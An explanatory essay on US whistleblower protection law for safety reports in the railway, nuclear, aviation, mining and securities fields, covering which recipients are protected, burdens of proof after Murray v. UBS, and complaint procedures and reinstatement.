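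In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act*, and section 118 rewrote the list of covered employers. The current text, in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, covers airlines and anyone who holds an FAA certificate for an aircraft's design, production or airworthiness, along with their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Contractors are covered only if they perform safety-sensitive functions, and OSHA takes the same view of subcontractors. No statute, regulation or court decision defines "supplier". A firm that sells ordinary bolts to Boeing may therefore be covered even if none of its work is safety-sensitive, but this will remain uncertain until a case tests it.

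Working abroad does not automatically remove protection, and a foreign company can count as a contractor. But an administrative law judge rejected a claim by a Chinese citizen whom a US company's Chinese subsidiary had fired in China. The worker had raised concerns about a Chinese subcontractor that allegedly made parts for US airlines' aircraft. The judge found too little connection to the United States, even though those aircraft would carry American passengers.

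The 2020 act also kept AIR21's focus on violations. An engineer who thought the 737 MAX's software was dangerous would still have needed a reasonable belief that it broke a federal rule or standard, and the FAA had certified the plane. Congress extended the law to the people best placed to find a design flaw but did not clearly protect them for warning about a flaw that the rules allow.

### Supervisors, regulators, police, Congress and the press

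Most industry laws protect a report to a supervisor or the industry's regulator. They vary more for other recipients.

| Recipient | Railway violation | Railway hazard | Nuclear | Aviation violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal safety regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local police | Yes | Yes, since the clause names no recipient | Possibly | Not listed |
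| Member of Congress | Yes | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, according to OSHA | Probably, as part of the federal government |
| Reporter | Not listed | Arguably | Yes, if it could lead regulators to investigate | Not listed |

Railway workers also gain some confidentiality by going to a federal regulator. Under the text published by OSHA, the Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security may not reveal the name of an employee who reports a violation without written consent from the employee, unless they refer the matter to the Attorney General.

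The nuclear law is relatively open to press disclosures because it protects "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the main nuclear statutes. OSHA's guidance applies this clause to a worker who gave information to a private company that passed it to regulators, and to one whose warning led co-workers to refuse unsafe work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act leaves less room for such reasoning because it protects reports only to a closed list of recipients, namely federal agencies, Congress and supervisors. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors had told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak financial controls. They sued under the Act, arguing that a newspaper story would cause the information to reach the government. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because the press was not on the list.

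The railway law's subsection on violations has a similar list of recipients, and it protects a worker who "directly" causes information to reach one of them. A conductor who tells a newspaper about a violation would therefore probably lose too, but could have a stronger case by describing the problem as a hazard.

### Digital Realty and the cost of telling only the boss

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty from 2010 to 2014, lost his job after telling senior management about possible violations of securities law. He had not reported them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he also did not use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects internal reports but would have required him to file a complaint within 180 days.

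Somers sued instead under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives whistleblowers more time to file, direct access to federal court and double back pay. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a violation "to the Commission". But it also forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, and Somers argued that these included his reports to management. An SEC rule of 2011 supported his argument.

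The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Somers in 2018. Justice Ginsburg's opinion held that courts must follow a statute's explicit definition, and the Court set aside the SEC's rule, as Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) reports. The Court thought the reference to Sarbanes-Oxley still had a purpose, because Dodd-Frank protects an employee who tells both the company and the SEC, even if the company retaliates only over the internal report. Somers's claim would probably have survived if he had also reported to the SEC before he was dismissed.

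The result fits both the statute's text and its purpose, since Congress wanted people to bring information to the SEC. But it gives employees an incentive to report outside the company, which is strange for employers who would rather hear about problems first. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, notes that the US Chamber of Commerce supported the narrow reading because it feared more lawsuits. Other commentators expected employees to bypass their companies and go straight to the regulator. The ruling does not affect the railway, nuclear or aviation laws, which all protect internal reports.

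Whom a whistleblower tells first can also matter. *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026) describes an anonymous source who gave a journalist evidence of foreign bribery. The journalist helped bring it to federal investigators, and the SEC took action against the company. In September 2026 the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the source could not collect a whistleblower award, because the source's later submission to the SEC had not contributed to the case. The dispute was about a reward, not retaliation, but the ruling may still discourage sources from approaching reporters first.

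Jones has lost a retaliation case of her own. By her account, she told her boss at Florida's health department in writing that she was considering a formal complaint about COVID-19 data, and the department fired her the following Monday. In July 2026 a state appeals court upheld a ruling against her because she had not yet filed the complaint. She has appealed. By contrast, the federal aviation law protects an employee who is "about to provide" information, as long as the employer knows it.

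### Security secrets: the MacLean case

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who flies undercover on passenger planes. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed marshals about a possible hijacking plot. Soon afterwards it sent a text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotel costs. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, but neither complaint changed the decision, so he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested when the story appeared, and the TSA reversed the decision within a day.

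The TSA later learned that MacLean was the source and fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information, a category of unclassified material whose release could harm transport security. The message had gone to ordinary mobile phones without that label, and the agency formally put it in that category only after firing him.

The law for federal employees has no general list of recipients, so it can protect a disclosure to a reporter. But it excludes public disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign affairs. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that neither exclusion applied to MacLean's disclosure. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that "law" alone did not include the TSA's secrecy regulations, because Congress had written "law,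 rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute. The statute behind those regulations did not itself prohibit the disclosure, because it let the TSA decide what to keep secret. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, dissented, arguing that a statute ordering an agency to forbid harmful disclosures does prohibit them.

Under Roberts's reading, an agency cannot remove whistleblower protection just by writing a regulation. He accepted that leaks of security information could endanger passengers, but said Congress or the President could address the risk. Federal employees can report wrongdoing that involves classified information to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers.

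Private-sector workers cannot rely on MacLean's victory. Railway and airline staff also handle sensitive security information, and the railway law's subsection on violations protects only "lawful" acts, so a railway could argue that an employee who broke the TSA's secrecy rules by talking to the press had no protection.

### Trade secrets and gagging contracts

A worker may need to show a regulator company secrets to prove a danger. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from federal and state trade-secret law to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements or lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from the employee. The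 act also covers contractors and consultants.

The immunity has two large gaps for safety reports. It does not cover disclosures to the press, and it applies only to suspected violations of law. An engineer who gives the FAA a confidential drawing of a part is covered if she suspects the part is illegal, but may not be if she thinks it is legal but likely to crack. The immunity also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

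A contract can also discourage reports that a statute protects. Joseph Macktal, an electrician at the Texas nuclear plant involved in the 1984 *Brown & Root* ruling, settled a retaliation claim under an agreement that limited his freedom to testify before regulators. In 1990 the NRC banned such terms. Its rule, 10 CFR 50.7(f), covers any employment agreement or settlement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity, which includes giving safety information to the NRC or the employer.

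The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids actions that impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, KBR, the successor to Brown & Root, became the first company the SEC penalised under the rule. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. It paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had silenced. In 2024, OpenAI employees invoked the same rule against the company's exit agreements.

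The railway and transit laws take a simpler approach: no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the worker's rights. This helps workers who know that a gagging clause is void. The SEC's approach does more for workers who don't know, because it penalises the company for writing the clause. AIR21 has neither provision.

### Should protection depend on the channel?

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that legal protection should not depend on whom a worker warns. A danger is equally real whoever hears about it, and a worker under pressure may not know which recipients a statute lists. Official channels can also fail. MacLean tried two before he told a reporter, and the publicity brought back the marshals within a day. A regulator that has already approved a dangerous product may be slow to admit its mistake.

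Employers and security agencies have good reasons to prefer approved channels. A regulator can demand records and inspect equipment before anyone makes an accusation public, and an employer can often fix the problem faster than a regulator or a newspaper can. A false alarm in the press can cause panic or ruin a business. An accurate warning can also do harm. If the TSA had not reversed its decision, MacLean's disclosure would have told potential hijackers which flights had no marshals.

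These reasons support conditions on going to the press, but they do not explain why Somers should have had weaker protection for telling his managers than for telling the SEC. They also do not explain why railway workers can report a violation to local police while the aviation law does not list local police. According to figures the Supreme Court cited, about 80 percent of those who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first. The figure covers only successful whistleblowers, but it suggests that many people report to their employer first even when no law requires it.

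A sensible rule would protect workers who go to the press if they reasonably believe the danger is serious and have either tried an official channel or have no time to do so. Britain and the European Union set similar conditions. The rule would probably have covered MacLean, while still letting an employer discipline someone who published security details before telling anyone who could fix the problem.

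## How does a worker prove retaliation?

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for a safety report. They usually cite a broken rule or a budget cut, and they hold most of the records that could prove otherwise. So even a worker who reported the right kind of problem to the right person must show that the report led to the punishment.

Most of the industry laws use the burdens of proof in AIR21, the aviation law of 2000. Congress first wrote these burdens for federal employees in 1989, because courts had been requiring whistleblowers to show that a disclosure was a "substantial" or even "predominant" factor in the action against them. It then extended the easier test to one industry after another. Justice Sotomayor recounted this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), now the leading case on how the burdens work.

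### What the worker must show

Under AIR21, the worker has to prove that they did something the statute protects, that the employer knew about it, that the employer took some unfavourable action, and that the protected act was a contributing factor in that action. The worker has to prove each of these by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

A worker can easily prove that the employer knew of a complaint if they made it to the manager who later fired them, but in a large company several people may share the decision. When Trevor Murray sued the securities firm UBS, the jury asked whether "UBS" meant the person with the final say or anyone who had contributed to the decision. The judge told jurors to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's complaints had affected the decision because of them. Under that approach, if a supervisor recommends firing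 a worker because of a report, the company can still be liable even if the boss who approves the dismissal has never heard of the report.

An employer's suspicion that a worker made a report can count as knowledge of it, as it does under the railway law's subsection on violations. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* (2019) applies the same rule to hazard reports, based on cases under similar statutes.

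A suspension or reprimand counts as harm, as a dismissal does, and sustained hostility can too. The Second Circuit considered such hostility in Cody Ziparo's second appeal. A colleague testified that one of Ziparo's managers had started driving an hour and 45 minutes to watch him move railcars for almost seven hours a day. Ziparo said the same manager phoned him each morning for about an hour to berate him over unfinished records.

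A worker can prove that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision without showing that it was the main reason or that the employer's stated reason is false.

### What the employer must prove in reply

A worker who proves all four points can still lose if the employer proves the same-action defence by clear and convincing evidence. This means the judge or jury must find the employer's account highly probable, a stricter test than "more likely than not" but less strict than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

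Curtis Rookaird, a BNSF conductor in Washington State, proved that a protected act had contributed to his dismissal but still lost his case. In February 2010 his crew tested the air brakes on a line of railcars, which took 20 to 40 minutes. A manager questioned the need for the test but did not stop it. About five hours into the shift, the crew was behind schedule and BNSF called it back to the depot. Rookaird left his timesheet unsigned and recorded that he had finished at 8:30 p.m. instead of 8:02. He then stayed to argue with a co-worker, and a manager told him three times to go home. BNSF fired him for inefficiency, dishonesty and insubordination.

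The trial judge found that the brake test had played a small part in the firing, because it caused some of the delay, but that BNSF would have fired Rookaird without it. Company policy allowed dismissal for a single act of gross dishonesty or insubordination, and the two crewmates who took part in the test kept their jobs. Eleven Ninth Circuit judges upheld that decision in *Parker v. BNSF Railway Company* (2025), named after the man who represented Rookaird's estate. They stressed that another judge or jury could have reached the opposite conclusion. An earlier jury had found for Rookaird, but the Ninth Circuit threw out its verdict because of a legal error by the trial judge.

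The Ninth Circuit also made clear that the employer must prove it would have taken the same action anyway, not just that it could have. This distinction matters because many workers have broken some rule that could justify firing them. The misaligned switch that CSX blamed on Ziparo could have derailed a train, but CSX had fired only six of the 17 employees it had charged with similar violations. The Second Circuit therefore held that a jury must decide whether CSX would have fired Ziparo anyway.

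### "But for" causation and the mining test

Most employment laws set a harder test for the worker, "but for" causation, under which the worker must prove that the punishment would not have happened without the protected act. Courts apply this test unless Congress has chosen another. OSHA applies it to section 11(c), the general safety law. OSHA's regulations once suggested that it was also enough for a report to be a "substantial reason" for the punishment, but the agency revised them in 2021 to make clear that the "but for" test governs.

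The employer also has to prove less in these cases. Courts commonly use a three-step method in which the worker presents some evidence of retaliation, the employer states a legitimate reason without having to prove it, and the worker must then prove that the reason is a pretext. Under AIR21, the employer must prove its defence, and the burden never returns to the worker.

A firing can have several "but for" causes, meaning causes without which it would not have happened, so the worker's complaint need not be the only one. If a manager fires a worker for missing an inspection but would have overlooked it had the worker not complained, both the missed inspection and the complaint are "but for" causes of the firing.

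Both standards therefore depend on what the employer would have done if the worker had stayed quiet. Under section 11(c), the worker's side must show that the employer probably would not have taken the same action. Under AIR21, once the worker has shown that the report played some part, the employer must show that it very probably would have. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence is often inconclusive, and when it is, the side with the burden of proof loses.

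The commission that hears mine cases developed a separate test for mining in two decisions, *Pasula* (1980) and *Robinette* (1981). The miner must show that a protected act was at least part of the mine operator's motive. The operator can then defend itself by showing that, more likely than not, it would have acted anyway because of the miner's unprotected conduct alone. This makes the test easier on employers than AIR21's and harder on them than section 11(c)'s. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected the test in *Thomas v. CalPortland*, holding that the words "because of" in the mining act require "but for" causation. Miners in the western states that court covers may therefore have to prove more than miners in Kentucky.

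### Murray v. UBS

Murray wrote research for UBS's clients on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Securities regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research in favour of their business. Schumacher told him to "write what the business line wanted". Schumacher had recently given Murray a very strong review, but he then recommended removing him from the staff. UBS fired Murray in February 2012 and later blamed the firing on difficult markets and a $2 billion loss on a trading desk in London.

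A jury awarded Murray $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that they must find "retaliatory intent". The court had imposed the same requirement on railway workers two years earlier in *Tompkins*, the case of a carman who refused to walk across a rail yard in winter.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. It held that a whistleblower does not need to prove "retaliatory intent," which it took to mean something like animus, or ill will. UBS had relied on the word "discriminate" in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Justice Sotomayor explained that to discriminate is to treat someone differently. A manager who moves a whistleblower out of a job because of the complaint breaks the law even if the manager sincerely thinks the person will be happier elsewhere. Congress chose the burdens of proof as the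 method for finding out why an employer acted, so a separate test of motive would add a requirement that Congress left out.

UBS objected that this would punish innocent employers. Suppose an employee's report drives away a client, leaving the employee with no work, and the company eliminates the job. The report caused the dismissal, but the company bore no grudge. Sotomayor answered that the court should ask whether the company would have eliminated the job if the client had left for another reason. If so, the company wins through the same-action defence. This protects a company with good records, but one that cannot reconstruct its reasons may have to pay even though it did nothing wrong. The Court acknowledged that the framework protects employers less than other frameworks do, and said that Congress had intended this in fields where public safety or well-being may depend on whistleblowers.

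Justice Alito, joined by Justice Barrett, agreed but added that the worker must still show intent, in the sense that the report was one of the employer's reasons for acting, even if the employer felt no hostility.

Murray's case was about mortgage bonds, but it governs safety law because the statutes share the same text. Sarbanes-Oxley takes its burdens of proof from AIR21, and so does the railway law, which is reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (“FRSA”) Whistleblower Digest* (2019). The Court also listed the nuclear, consumer product, food and car laws as using the same framework. Trade associations for railways and airlines filed briefs in the case, as did a group of lawyers for railway workers.

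### The fight over the jury instruction

Murray's victory at the Supreme Court did not restore his award, because the justices left another of UBS's arguments to the lower court. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held by two votes to one that this wording was too loose, and vacated the verdict again.

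Judge Park's majority opinion found two faults in the jury instruction. The words "tended to" could let a jury rule for Murray because whistleblowing often gets people fired, even if it had not helped cause his own firing. And a report might "affect" a dismissal without helping to cause it, for instance if it led the company to consult a lawyer before firing someone it had already decided to fire. The majority held that a contributing factor must actually help cause the decision.

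Judge Pérez dissented because she thought no reasonable juror would misread the instruction so badly. She pointed out that neither side had argued at trial about what usually happens to whistleblowers. The jurors' question about who counted as UBS showed they were thinking about why the company had fired Murray. The majority's definition is sensible, but Pérez had the better argument about this jury. Still, the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, and the majority would not assume the wording made no difference.

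Murray asked the Supreme Court to take the case a second time, but it refused on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). That left him without a verdict more than 13 years after UBS fired him. Other appeals courts have long defined "contributing factor" in the words the Second Circuit rejected, and the Ninth Circuit used them again in Rookaird's case three months after the ruling. The practical difference is probably small, because the Ninth Circuit also requires the report to have played some real part in the decision.

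### Railway cases after Murray

Before 2024, the appeals courts disagreed about whether railway workers had to prove a retaliatory motive. The Third and Ninth Circuits did not require it, but the Seventh and Eighth did, and the Second joined them in 2020. The strictest line of cases began with the Eighth Circuit's *Kuduk v. BNSF* in 2014, which required "intentional retaliation". The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board refused to follow *Kuduk*, calling its statement of the law "conclusory and contrary to the weight of precedent" (quoted in LexBlog, 2019). The Eighth Circuit repeated the requirement in January 2020, as Robbins, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, reported at the time.

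The Second Circuit changed course in Ziparo's second appeal, decided the day after the Supreme Court refused Murray's petition. It dropped the motive requirement from *Tompkins* and held that close timing alone can be enough to show that a report contributed. CSX had argued that AIR21's burdens of proof apply only inside the Labor Department, so a worker who moves the case to federal court must prove "but for" causation. The Second Circuit rejected this, as had every other appeals court to decide the point. Under CSX's reading, the same claim would have faced a different test just because the department had missed its deadline.

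*Kuduk* is hard to defend after *Murray* if "intentional retaliation" means hostility. Employers in the Midwest could still argue that the phrase means only that the report was one of the railway's reasons, as Alito described. On that reading, *Kuduk* would add little to the statute.

### Timing, unequal discipline and changing stories

Since few managers put a retaliatory reason in writing, workers mostly rely on circumstantial evidence, usually starting with timing. UBS, for example, fired Murray about a month after his second complaint. *A Guide for Railroad Whistleblower Claims* (Goetsch, 2026) lists close timing as enough by itself to prove that a worker's report contributed to the employer's action. The law for federal employees explicitly allows them to prove contribution by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted within a reasonable time afterwards.

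But a punishment that comes soon after a report may not be retaliation. A worker who expects to be disciplined has a reason to file a report first, and something else may happen between the report and the punishment, such as the switch accident in Ziparo's case.

Evidence that a worker was disciplined more harshly than others helps to distinguish retaliation from coincidence. No two workers are identical in every way except for the report, so courts look for people who did roughly the same thing. This comparison hurt Rookaird's case because his crewmates had worked just as slowly but had not falsified a timesheet or refused to leave. Ziparo's comparison was more favourable, and he had other evidence of selective treatment. One of his two supervisors stated that the other would secretly watch an employee he wanted to get rid of and let the violations pile up. The accused supervisor had received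 a warning because of Ziparo's complaint, and he presented the case against Ziparo at the disciplinary hearing.

An employer's changing explanations can also persuade a jury that it retaliated. If a company blames a budget cut in the dismissal letter and poor work at trial, jurors may doubt both reasons. But the explanation has to change in substance. Rookaird's side argued that his dismissal letter never used the terms "gross dishonesty" and "insubordination", but the argument failed because the letter described the conduct and cited the rules he had broken.

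### When the report reveals the worker's own mistake

Sometimes an employer learns of a worker's misconduct only because the worker reported something, so in one sense the report contributed to the punishment. The Labor Department's board used to treat the report and the punishment in such cases as "inextricably intertwined," which almost guaranteed that the worker would prove contribution. Taken to its limit, this approach would let workers escape discipline for anything they confessed, and the board has since backed away from it.

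Courts have generally resisted that result. In *Koziara v. BNSF* (2016), a track foreman reported an injury, and the railway learned while investigating it that he had taken used railway ties. BNSF fired him for theft. The Seventh Circuit overturned a jury verdict in his favour because the report had led to the discovery of the theft but was not the reason for the dismissal.

*Murray* supports a similar approach, drawn from *Watson v. Department of Justice* (1995). Watson, a Border Patrol agent, saw a colleague shoot a man and did not report it until the next day. The government fired him for the delay. The Federal Circuit asked whether the agency would have fired him if it had learned the same facts from someone else, and ruled against him. This test lets an employer punish a worker for misconduct that his own report reveals, but not for making the report.

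The test works badly when the employer punishes a worker for reporting too late. In the Eighth Circuit's *Blackorby v. BNSF Railway* (2017), the railway had disciplined a worker for failing to report an injury promptly. A jury awarded him damages for emotional distress, but the court reversed because the instructions had not required jurors to find intentional retaliation. Asking what BNSF would have done without the report makes little sense, because there would have been no late report to punish. Such discipline also gives workers who miss the deadline a reason not to report at all. A better question is whether the railway enforces deadlines as strictly for paperwork it wants to receive as for injury reports, which it has reason to discourage.

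### A late form under three standards

Suppose a worker reports a hazard, and three weeks later the employer suspends them for handing in a form late. Records show that 20 comparable employees also handed in forms late, and that the employer suspended two and did not discipline the rest. The supervisor who recommended the worker's suspension mentioned the hazard report in an email, so a jury accepts that the report played some part in the suspension.

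The worker points out that the employer suspended only two of 20 late filers, or 10 percent. The employer replies that this worker was more than a week late. Only four of the 20 were that late, including both who were suspended, so the rate for that group is 50 percent. The employer then adds that this was the worker's second offence. Three of the four were repeat offenders, again including both who were suspended, so the rate rises to 67 percent.

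These rates are only a starting point for estimating what would have happened without the report, and groups of three or four people are very small. But if the jury has nothing better and uses one of these rates as its estimate, the results are as follows.

| Standard | 10 percent chance of suspension anyway | 50 percent | 67 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 (contributing factor) | Worker wins | Worker wins | Worker probably wins, because two in three is short of "highly probable" |
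| Mining commission's test | Worker wins | Worker wins, because the employer has not tipped the balance | Employer wins |
| Section 11(c) ("but for") | Worker wins | Employer wins, because the worker has not tipped the balance | Employer wins |

The worker wins under every standard if the jury compares all 20 late filers, so the choice of comparison group can matter as much as the legal test. The employer knows why it suspended two people and spared 18, while the worker may have to go to court to get the records. Under AIR21, the employer must produce a convincing explanation, but under section 11(c), a gap in those records can defeat the worker's case.

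## What happens after a complaint, and what can a worker win?

A worker who suffers retaliation over a safety report usually has to start with a government agency rather than a court. The agency is MSHA in mining and OSHA under the other laws in the table below. Filing is easy. According to OSHA, a railway worker can complain by phone, online or on paper, in any language, and the date of the call or postmark counts as the filing date. Meeting the deadline is harder, and OSHA extends it only in limited circumstances.

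The trucking entries follow the text in OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*, and the mining entries follow the U.S. Code's *Procedure for enforcement*. The other entries come from the relevant statutes and OSHA's 2024 chart. Interim reinstatement means the worker gets the job back while the case continues.

| Law | Deadline to file | Kick-out to federal court | Interim reinstatement | Limits on damages |
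|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 180 days | After 210 days | Yes, if OSHA finds reasonable cause | Punitive damages up to $250,000 |
| Trucking | 180 days | After 210 days | Yes, if OSHA finds reasonable cause | Punitive damages up to $250,000 |
| Nuclear | 180 days | After one year | Only after a hearing and a recommended decision for the worker | No punitive damages from the Labor Department |
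| Aviation | 90 days | None | Yes, if OSHA finds reasonable cause | No punitive damages |
| Mining | 60 days | None | Yes, unless the complaint is frivolous | The statute names no punitive damages |
| Section 11(c) | 30 days | None | Only if a federal court orders it | Punitive damages, with no cap listed |

### From OSHA to the court of appeals

The AIR21 procedure begins with a screening. Under the text published by OSHA, the Labor Department must dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the complaint gives some reason to think the protected act contributed to the punishment. It must also stop if the employer can already prove the same-action defence. If an airline mechanic says she lost her job a week after reporting a missed inspection, the timing alone would probably get her complaint past the screening.

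OSHA then tells the airline the mechanic's allegations and the evidence for them. The airline can reply in writing and meet the investigator to present statements from witnesses. OSHA has 60 days for all this under the statute, and 30 under the nuclear law, but investigations often take much longer. After the deadline, a worker can ask OSHA to stop investigating and decide on the evidence it has.

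At this stage OSHA needs only reasonable cause to believe the complaint has merit. If it finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement, back pay and compensation. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, or 60 days under the pipeline law. If neither does, the order becomes final and no court can review it. An objection suspends every part of the order except reinstatement, as OSHA explained when it wrote the aviation rules.

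At the hearing, an administrative law judge, who is a Labor Department official, hears evidence from both sides and decides without a jury. The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, whose decisions the Secretary of Labor may review, and then to a federal court of appeals. Workers whose complaints OSHA has rejected can use all these stages too, a large advantage over section 11(c), under which they can only ask OSHA to look at the file again.

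The parties can settle at any point before the final order, but the Labor Department has to be a party to the agreement. Under the nuclear law, the department cannot settle a case without the worker's consent.

### Leaving for federal court

Railway workers and truck drivers can use the kick-out right if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 210 days and they have not delayed the case in bad faith. An OSHA decision is not final if someone objects to it, and neither is a judge's ruling that is still under appeal.

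As a result, the right to go to court is available in almost any contested railway case. The AIR21 timetable allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 days for objections and 120 days after the hearing for the final order. These add up to exactly 210 days, which leaves no time for the hearing. Even if the department met every deadline, a worker could often go to court if the employer used the full time to object.

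The court considers the case from the beginning, so it may reach a different result from OSHA's, for or against the worker. Under the railway and trucking laws, either side can insist on a jury. Daniel Monohon and Brandon Fresquez, the two BNSF track inspectors, both won their cases before juries. The nuclear law lets workers go to court after a year, but its text does not mention juries. The food and consumer product laws also let a worker sue within 90 days of OSHA's findings, even if OSHA acted quickly.

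Aviation workers have no kick-out right. According to the National Law Review, an administrative law judge decides their claims and they cannot ask for a jury. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer who waits years for a decision cannot move the case to a trial court, while a railway worker with the same complaint could do so after seven months. Congress amended AIR21 in 2020 and 2024 but did not add a kick-out right either time.

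### Can OSHA really get a worker's job back early?

On paper, a preliminary reinstatement order is the most valuable remedy OSHA can give a worker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the order takes effect as soon as a railway receives it, even if the railway objects.

Employers have argued that it is unfair to make them take someone back before a judge has heard any witnesses. Roadway Express, a trucking company, made this argument after the Labor Department ordered it to reinstate a driver, Jerry Hufstetler. In *Brock v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require a full hearing before reinstatement, but that the department must tell the employer the substance of the evidence and let it respond. The department had not shown Roadway the evidence its investigator collected. Congress later wrote the employer's rights to learn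 the evidence and respond to it into AIR21.

A separate opinion in the case argued that employers deserved a proper hearing, since an agency that takes as long as the department did has time to hold one. The department had taken 11 months to decide that Hufstetler should have his job back, and by then 14 months had passed since the firing. This is a fair criticism of the department, but a hearing would have made Hufstetler wait even longer. A faster investigation would be better for both sides.

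A more practical problem is that an employer may ignore the order. The Third Circuit's *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024) concerned two Exxon analysts, Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, who had complained internally that the company had overestimated the value of its oil and gas production by about $20 billion. Exxon fired them, and in October 2022 the Labor Department ordered it to reinstate them under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the AIR21 procedure. Exxon refused. The analysts asked a federal court in New Jersey to enforce the order, but the judge ruled that the court had no power to do so.

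By April 2024 their case had been in the department for more than 1,150 days. Two months later they used their kick-out right to take the case to federal court. An administrative law judge then closed the agency case, which ended the reinstatement order. Because there was no longer an order to enforce, the Third Circuit vacated the New Jersey ruling and sent the case back for dismissal. It never decided whether a court could have enforced the order while it existed, and other courts have disagreed on the point, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*. A worker with a preliminary reinstatement order therefore risks losing it by moving the case to court.

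The disagreement comes from the wording of AIR21, which allows lawsuits to enforce orders issued under its paragraph (3). That paragraph covers final orders, but preliminary orders are issued under paragraph (2). Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for whistleblowers, calls this a drafting oversight and wants Congress to fix it. In *Gulden*, the Labor Department sided with the analysts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Exxon in a brief backed by the Association of American Railroads, *U.S. Chamber Supplemental Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024).

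The employers' reading is more literal, but it fits poorly with a statute that says objections shall not suspend reinstatement. Congress had no reason to keep an order in force if nobody could enforce it. Truck drivers have a stronger case because their law covers any order issued under the whole subsection, including preliminary ones. The railway law also refers broadly to orders issued through the AIR21 procedure. The transit law, passed at the same time, copies AIR21's narrower wording.

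### How miners get back to work while the case runs

Mining law deals with the problem much earlier. MSHA must begin investigating a miner's complaint within 15 days. If it finds that the complaint was "not frivolously brought", it applies to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears mine cases. The commission must then order the miner's immediate reinstatement until the case ends, even if the evidence is thin or the miner's return would be awkward for the operator.

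The mine operator can ask for a hearing, but only on whether the complaint is frivolous. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission to hold it within 10 days of the request unless someone shows compelling reasons for delay. If the operator does not ask for a hearing, a judge rules on the application immediately. In a decision on the standard, the commission cited the Senate committee's explanation that a complaint passes if it "appears to have merit". A miner who had reported bad roof supports shortly before being fired could meet this test without disproving the operator's explanation for the firing.

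MSHA meanwhile continues its investigation and has 90 days to tell the miner whether it thinks the operator broke the law. If it does, the government brings the case before the commission. Miners have no kick-out right, but if MSHA finds no violation, they have 30 days to bring the case to the commission themselves.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Most discrimination complaints filed on behalf of miners in 2014* describes a worker who maintained a dust collector at a cement plant in California. The company suspended and then fired him in April 2014, soon after he contacted the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) about hazards. When MSHA applied for temporary reinstatement, the company agreed to "economic reinstatement", which means paying a miner to stay at home. It later settled by giving him his job back with back pay, and a judge approved the settlement that December.

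Early reinstatement matters because most people cannot live without wages for long. A fired miner who had to wait three years, as the Exxon analysts did, would probably have to take another job or accept a poor settlement, so even an employer with no defence would benefit from delay. Temporary reinstatement largely removes that advantage, because the operator has to pay the miner however long the case takes. Co-workers also see that a person who complained still has a job.

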